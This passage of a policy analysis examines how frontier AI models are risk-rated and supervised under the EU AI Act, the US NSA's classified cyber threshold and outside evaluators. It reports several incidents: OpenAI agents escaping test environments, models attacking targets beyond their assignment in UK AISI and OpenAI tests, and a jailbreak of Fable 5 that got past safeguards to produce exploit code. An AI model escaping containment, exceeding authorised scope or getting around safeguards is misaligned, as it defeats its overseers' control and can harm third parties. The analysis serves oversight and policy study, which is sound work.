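All of this goes into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the signatory sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The report also includes the outside evaluators' reports, or a reason why there are none.

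A Model Report gives officials much more information than the summaries that California collects. For each important test, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it answered. These can expose poor elicitation. If a model refused 20% of the tasks and the company counted the refusals as failures, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five samples shows a refusal. For a fault that affects 5% of the answers, the chance falls to 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples if it suspects a problem.

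The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch, so customers may already be using the model if the office finds the tier too low. The public sees less than the office does, because signatories publish only summarised versions of their frameworks and reports, and only "as necessary". An outsider can't tell from a company's website whether it has sent the office a thorough report, a thin one or none.

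A framework can also have every required heading without being good. METR drew on the Code to write a template for companies to fill in. The August version (METR, 2025) has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. In the November version, METR (2025) warns that it doesn't believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Signatories and everyone else

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Mistral's signature is the most interesting because the company never answered the OECD's questionnaire and had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it. A law that makes it unattractive not to sign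 seems to reach at least one developer that voluntary schemes did not. However, Mistral's commitments under the safety chapter apply only to models in the systemic-risk category.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. They must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses, according to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A non-signatory such as Meta could in principle use different tiers, or none, if it convinced the Commission that its method was adequate. Signatories have an easier way to start showing compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

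### Leaving the high-risk list

The Act's other rating concerns AI systems, the finished products that companies build with models. An annex lists sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and migration, and a system intended for one of them counts as high-risk. Its provider then has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider can avoid these duties if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

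- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Suppose a company sells software for handling job applications. A version that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a form probably performs a narrow procedural task. A version that scores applicants on their likely performance profiles them, so the exemption isn't available. Many products fall between these two. Software that moves applications it marks as incomplete to the bottom of the pile could count as preparation, but if recruiters never read that far, it has effectively rejected those applicants.

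The provider makes this decision before it sells the system and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must document its assessment, give the documentation to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. If an authority later finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules, it can fine the provider as well as requiring it to comply. Unlike the rebuttal for large models, the exemption depends mostly on what the provider intends the system to do, so it may not involve any testing.

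The Commission was supposed to explain the exemption, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It published drafts in May and took comments until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Under the drafts, having a person check a system's output doesn't change the system's class, because oversight doesn't change what the system is for (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*). The exemption could turn out narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

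### How many systems are hard to classify

The best-known attempt to classify a large set of real systems is from 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, reviewed 106 systems that businesses used. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't clearly classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

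For self-classification, the unclear 40% matters more than either of the other figures. About 19 of the 106 systems would count as high-risk if every provider resolved its doubts in its own favour, and about 61 would if every provider resolved them cautiously. Providers could do either without lying, so a register they filled in this way would reflect how they treat doubt more than how risky their products are.

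The study is only early evidence, however. appliedAI did the classifying itself, so the result shows how uncertain one group of assessors was, not how often two providers would disagree about the same product. The sample was also not drawn at random from the European market, and the final Act has conditions for exemption that the original proposal lacked. Those conditions settle some cases but create new doubts about what words like "narrow" and "preparatory" mean. No later study of similar size appears to have repeated the exercise with the final text, though giving the same 100 product descriptions to several providers and authorities would be a cheap way to measure consistency.

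### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have ended registration for systems that providers had themselves exempted. The Commission reasoned that these systems pose no significant risk, so making providers register them would be a disproportionate burden (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). This assumes that the providers classified the systems correctly, which the register was supposed to help people check.

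The final regulation kept the duty to register but shortened the form. In its recitals, the European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A provider still has to describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on for the exemption, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows. It no longer has to list the countries where it sells the system or give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, a phrase from the earlier text in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

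A competitor or journalist can still notice when a provider registers software for ranking applicants as performing a narrow procedural task. But they can't see the provider's reasoning, and a national authority has to request it separately for each system. The form also doesn't show the authority which exempted systems are on sale in its country. Article 49 puts entries for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section of the database.

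The Omnibus also postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until then no provider has to document an exemption, so there is no record of how companies use it. A system already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of August 2030. A provider whose system is hard to classify can therefore gain a good deal by launching before the rules start.

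Another amendment lowered the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than the EU's definition of a small business. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, it is now whichever is lower. The maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million has therefore fallen from €15 million to €3 million. If that company would save €300,000 by wrongly exempting a system, the chance of paying the maximum fine would now have to be 10% to cancel the gain, up from 2% before the amendment.

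Other changes strengthened supervision. The AI Office is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, AI Office officials would check the exemption. They can order access to the system, bring in outside auditors and enter the company's premises within the EU. If a company won't cooperate, they can also fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that is up to about $2.7 million a day.

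### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a 10% chance of paying the European maximum equals about 55 days' delay, compared with about two hours for the Californian fine.

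The AI Office sent its first formal questions within the month. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set, on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

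The Commission has not named the recipients. Arab 48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. But Mondaq links that number to the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing.

The Commission became more outspoken after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall, the Act's harshest measure, in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's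 *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers report.

The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler. Insiders are a promising source of information for the same reason as in California. No fine or order over a model's risk rating appears to have become public by early December. On 2 December, the law's ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent started to apply. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaking the ban can cost 7% of turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for a false risk rating.

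### What the training-data summaries suggest

Only the AI Office can count the Model Reports, but providers of general-purpose models must also publish summaries of their training data, which anyone can look for. Publishing a summary is much easier than rating a model's risk, because the company already knows what it trained on, needs no tests, and doesn't have to judge whether anything is "significant" or "acceptable". A year after this duty took effect, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance.

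Some of them may have had a good reason, since providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission hasn't said how many companies did publish, so 30 could be most of the market or a small part of it. A summary can also attract copyright lawsuits, a risk that a confidential Model Report doesn't carry.

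Even so, the record is a reason to expect poor compliance where nobody checks. The Commission could list the missing summaries largely by looking at what companies had published, but it takes expert work to detect a Model Report that gives a low rating with a weak justification. The leading developers will probably send their reports on time, because they are in close contact with the AI Office and have the staff. Smaller providers that have just crossed 10²⁵ operations are more likely to report late or not at all, especially if they don't realise that the law presumes their model dangerous.

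### Rebutting a presumption and walking out of a category

Under both of the Act's ratings, a product starts in the more demanding category and the provider can argue that it belongs elsewhere, but the ratings differ in whom the provider must persuade.

| | Very large general-purpose models | Systems for listed high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What puts the product in the category | Training compute | Intended purpose |
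| Who decides whether it leaves | The Commission | The provider |
| Where the reasons go | To the Commission, with the notification | Into the provider's files, unless an authority asks |
| If no official examines the case | It stays in | It stays out |

An understaffed regulator therefore makes opposite mistakes under the two procedures. Suppose the providers of 1,000 products, 700 harmless and 300 dangerous, all want them out of the demanding category, and officials can examine only 5% of the products but always judge correctly. If providers decide for themselves, all 1,000 products leave and officials bring back about 15 of the dangerous ones, so 285 remain under-rated. If providers have to persuade the officials, about 35 harmless products leave and 665 remain over-rated, with expensive duties that protect nobody.

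Both of the EU's choices look reasonable. Few companies train models above 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission could examine every rebuttal properly, and one under-rated model might do enormous damage. Companies sell far more recruitment and credit systems than officials could review, and a mistake in rating one usually harms fewer people. But the choice for high-risk systems depends on later checks to deter false exemptions, and the Omnibus made those checks harder by removing companies' reasons from the register.

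The European Parliament proposed a middle option in 2023. A provider that thought its listed system was not high-risk would have sent its reasons to the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The authority would at least have had these reasons on file for later investigations. But in the example, officials would have had time to read only 50 of the 1,000 files before the deadline, and the other 950 products would have left the high-risk category without review.

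## The US government's classified threshold for cyber capability

California and the European Union mostly leave developers to rate their own models. The US federal government has acted through executive orders instead of a statute. In 2023 it required developers to hand over their test results. Since June 2026, under a new order from President Donald Trump, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and employs hackers, has been in charge of rating models against a secret threshold. Developers can choose whether to cooperate. But ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used a different power against Anthropic, which then switched off its two newest models.

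### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) applied to large general-purpose models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks on many kinds of target, and evading human control by deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

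Officials couldn't know which models met the definition without testing them, so the order used training compute until the Commerce Department set better criteria. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it was 10²³.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to make developers report their training plans, how they protected their models against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour. However, until the government published guidance on such tests, developers had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run. In theory, requiring disclosure but not testing encourages companies not to test, though this probably mattered little for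 the largest developers, which were running such tests anyway.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The government does not appear to have published what companies submitted under the order, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned anything that the companies' system cards left out.

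### The order of June 2026

Trump's replacement, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
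3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

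The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public launch. If a developer gives its partners three weeks with a model, the government could have it 51 days before the public does. Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it. That draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

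Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about released models, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. But the NSA can't run a benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so the government still depends on developers to come forward before release, when an early warning would be most useful.

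The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not meet the order's definition, although Biden's order would have covered it.

Federal agencies also competed over who should do the testing. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That month the *Washington Post* reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over the task, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order put the NSA in the lead. CAISI had been publishing some of its findings, but Republican Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) refers to reports that the center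 had been told to stop. If those reports are correct, the public lost a source of independent test results the same month the classified benchmark was created.

### What the August framework leaves undisclosed

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the resulting framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

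| Part of the scheme | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| Who decides, and for how long the government gets access | Public, in the order |
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified; shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Framework | Unclassified but unpublished; partly leaked |
| Models rated as covered | Not disclosed |
| Trusted partners | Neither the names nor the criteria |
| Participating companies | Not officially listed |

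People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one (customers can use it but not download it) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees' access would be limited. Limiting access could hinder a company whose staff use the new model in their own research.

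Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share near-final versions of their models instead of early ones. Near-final versions show what the public will get, but a government that sees only those would have missed the prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

The government has revealed little since August about how the reviews are going. Late that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October the agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling models that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. One is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. As of early December, no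 agency appears to have announced that any model had reached the classified threshold, including Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical.

### The case for and against a secret threshold

Keeping the test questions secret stops models from learning the answers in training, a problem OpenAI had to guard against when it tested Astra. If published, the NSA's questions might also show adversaries which attacks the agency considers difficult.

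Hiding the threshold as well makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it. If the line were publicly set at 60% of a group of hacking tasks, a developer whose model scored 62% would gain a lot by lowering the score three points, for example by giving the NSA a version that refuses more requests, while a developer at 75% would gain nothing from the same drop. If developers know only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, a three-point drop takes 7.5 percentage points off either developer's chance of being covered. Secrecy therefore greatly weakens the incentive to lower scores for developers just above the line, but creates a small one for developers elsewhere in the range.

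Developers can also work out roughly where the threshold is by comparing their own hacking test scores with the NSA's decision on each model. If each new model scores in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be, three decisions narrow that range from 40 points to 5. The NSA can prevent this by moving the threshold, but companies then lose what little ability they had to plan.

The leaked definition also makes planning harder, since whether a model is state of the art depends on what competitors have released. A model might be covered in May but not in August, after a rival has overtaken it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

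The public can't check whether the NSA makes good decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside could catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. They could check the benchmark without publishing it, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. However, these centres already work for the agencies they would be reviewing, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

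Semafor is less worried about the secrecy. It argues that there is little to hide yet because the science of AI safety is so immature, though it accepts that nobody would approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. It says the reviews mainly give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

That argument is a much stronger reason to hide the tasks than to hide everything else. The government could publish a general description of the threshold, the number of models it has rated as covered and the criteria for trusted partners without helping anyone cheat. The Federation of American Scientists recommends publishing those criteria. Outsiders still couldn't check an individual rating, but they could notice if the NSA rated every new model as covered, or none.

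### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

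The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and officials had described their evidence only orally. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

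Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak would score close to 0 for capability gain on the scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November, and could not get a high rating. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and the government does not appear to have published its own evidence.

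Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not require review by other agencies. He attributed the department's assessments to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can have a gap, but outsiders cannot verify either one.

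### What "voluntary" means

The order's ban on compulsory licensing did not stop the Commerce Department from demanding a licence ten days later, because the ban limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had described the scheme as "voluntary in form". When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's route.

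The government made a request of OpenAI instead of sending it a letter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and GPT-5.6 Sol began as a restricted preview. OpenAI may have agreed with the request on its merits, but a company that had just watched a competitor disable its best models would find it hard to refuse.

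Both cases predate the framework, so they show what the government can do to a developer that has cooperated informally, but not how it treats one that completes the full review. The suspension came even though Anthropic had worked with US officials on safeguard testing in the weeks before the launch and its testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

### Candour under threat

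The threat of suspension can discourage a developer from reporting its own problems. For example, a company might find a minor way around its model's safeguards. If it tells officials, there might be a 20% chance that the government suspends the model. If it keeps quiet, there might be a 10% chance that someone else reports the flaw and the government then suspends the model. Suspension would do the company the same damage in either case, so it would keep quiet.

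Officials could change that by treating self-reported flaws more leniently, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend for offenders who confess. In the example, they would have to cut the chance of suspension after a voluntary report to below 10%, perhaps by promising not to act on flaws that give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. More outside testing would also help. If it raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected loss from silence would be 30, and the company would do better by reporting. The Fable 5 case made outside exposure look more likely, because the report came from researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models.

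After the suspension, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Officials can check whether they receive most of these, but a developer could withhold its doubts without them easily finding out. Three days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had publicly admitted that the biological rating of Mythos 5 was a much less clear judgement than earlier ones. That admission did not cause the suspension, which was about cyber risk, but the people who write the next system card may hesitate to include a similar one.

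Developers still volunteer awkward findings, though. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director disclosed that US companies had recently told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and companies jointly concluded that there was no immediate, widespread threat, The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports. It is encouraging that the companies came forward, but the statement does not identify the cryptography, and outsiders cannot judge from it how quickly or completely the companies reported what they knew.

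### Companies, China and the NSA's own interest

A month's review disadvantages a developer most when its rivals don't have to wait. The leading developers reportedly wanted a single review that would also bind Meta and xAI. In its post about restoring Fable 5, Anthropic likewise asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would be fairer and leave fewer dangerous models unreviewed. They would also suit companies that already have large safety teams and good contacts in Washington.

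The government has competing aims too. Trump said he rejected the 90-day draft because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". A similar concern may explain why the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. In August, Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the administration wanted American open models to become a leading choice worldwide.

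From a safety point of view, the exclusion is backwards because open models, if anything, need testing before release more than closed ones do. A government can make a company switch off a closed model, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The exclusion may do little harm while the best American open models are well behind the closed ones. But a developer with a borderline model could avoid the review by releasing it openly, which would leave the public with fewer protections.

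The NSA's hackers could also benefit from a month with a model that finds unknown software flaws before anyone else has it. That gives the agency a reason to set the threshold low, so that it covers more models, while the White House's desire for fast releases is a reason to set it higher. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, and it creates a clearinghouse to get software flaws repaired. But because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may keep a flaw it finds during a review secret and use it against foreign targets. A developer that worries about this has another reason to be guarded.

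### A court order instead of a letter

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill would focus on harms that cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, nearly the same figures as in California's law. It would require notice of incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The government would need a court order to suspend a model.

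Under such a rule, officials would have had to show a judge the Amazon report, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models before hundreds of millions of people lost access. A developer could also predict more easily what would happen if it reported a minor flaw, which should make it more candid. The disadvantage is that a hearing takes time. If a model really were helping attackers take down a power grid, even a few days of argument could allow serious harm, so a court would need to be able to act within hours and hear the full case later.

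The draft bill would also help its author. The government would bear the burden of proof, though it knows less about the model than the developer does and would get much of its evidence from the developer's own tests. Unless the law also required a minimum amount of testing, or gave officials the right to run their own tests, a developer with little evidence about its model's dangers might be the hardest to suspend.

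## Outside evaluators as a check on the developer's rating

A regulator that can't test a model itself and doesn't want to rely on the developer's tests can turn to an outside evaluator. UK AISI, METR, Irregular and SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities) have all tested leading models, usually on terms the developer sets.

Outside evaluators can contest a low rating more easily than they can confirm it. If a developer claims that its model can't write working exploits, an evaluator can refute the claim by getting the model to write one. Failing to get one proves little, because capability tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the follow-up to *Declare and Justify*, concludes that current methods can't overcome this limitation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating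 frontier AI systems* also says the science is too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. To confirm a low rating, an evaluator therefore has to examine how the developer tested the model as well as the model itself.

### What an evaluator needs from the developer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

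| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting it and reading its answers and reasoning, including versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Training it further, and seeing how probable each output is | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 | Large gains in capability |
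| AL3 | Viewing and changing its internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the result |

Even the lowest level includes versions without safeguards, so that evaluators don't mistake refusals for inability.

Evaluators with AL2 access can see the model's output probabilities, so they need far fewer samples. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask the question has a 39% chance of seeing that answer in 500 attempts. One who can see the probabilities and knows what to look for can check the answer's probability directly. Training the model further on dangerous material may also bring out abilities that prompting misses.

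Information about the developer's own tests helps an evaluator judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a lack of effort. Transcripts would show this best, but developers have sometimes offered much less. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is another claim outsiders can't check.

Time is often the resource outside evaluators lack most. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra, narrowed its assessment, and then got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no developer that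 had allowed more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's methods on a closed model. They think developers could already offer AL2.

An evaluator also needs the freedom to publish. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to keep editorial control over their reports. The developer could redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. However, Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A developer could then end every assessment that was going badly and let the rest be published. A public notice at the start of each assessment would at least let outsiders count the missing reports.

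A regulator can use findings that the public never sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that the company and the body overseeing the evaluator should receive the full report, including confidential material. Everyone else would get a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, findings and limits.

Researchers without an agreement have less freedom still. Leading companies' terms of service forbid them from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, even to assess a threat to national security, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but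 anyone can download those models.

### UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier leading models. A month later a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports.

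Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Success in a simulation may also overstate what a model could do to a well-defended network. UK AISI was already building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

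These results did not change Anthropic's rating or release plans. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model, and it had no cyber tier to revise. But UK AISI, which had nothing to sell, gave outsiders independent evidence and put competing developers' models through the same test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. In UK AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5.

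On 28 September, UK AISI published findings about Astra that were more awkward for the developer. It had tested a pre-release version in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. Socket, a software security company, reports in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model may behave well in ordinary coding work and stray more often in a hacking exercise with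 its filters off. UK AISI's figure doesn't show how often customers will see such behaviour. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought that the problem seen in Sol had largely been fixed in Astra.

Astra went on sale on 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI's post. OpenAI released it despite already knowing of outside findings like these, which its system card described, although Socket notes that the launch announcement left them out. The findings couldn't have raised Astra's cyber rating, which was already Critical. They were also about what Astra tends to do, while OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do, so a regulator looking only at the tier would have missed them.

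Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes another outside test, reports that the model improved greatly on hacking tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware but solved none in the hardest group. This result doesn't refute the Critical rating, though it might suggest the rating was too high, because OpenAI had already seen Astra produce serious exploits.

### How companies respond to outside findings

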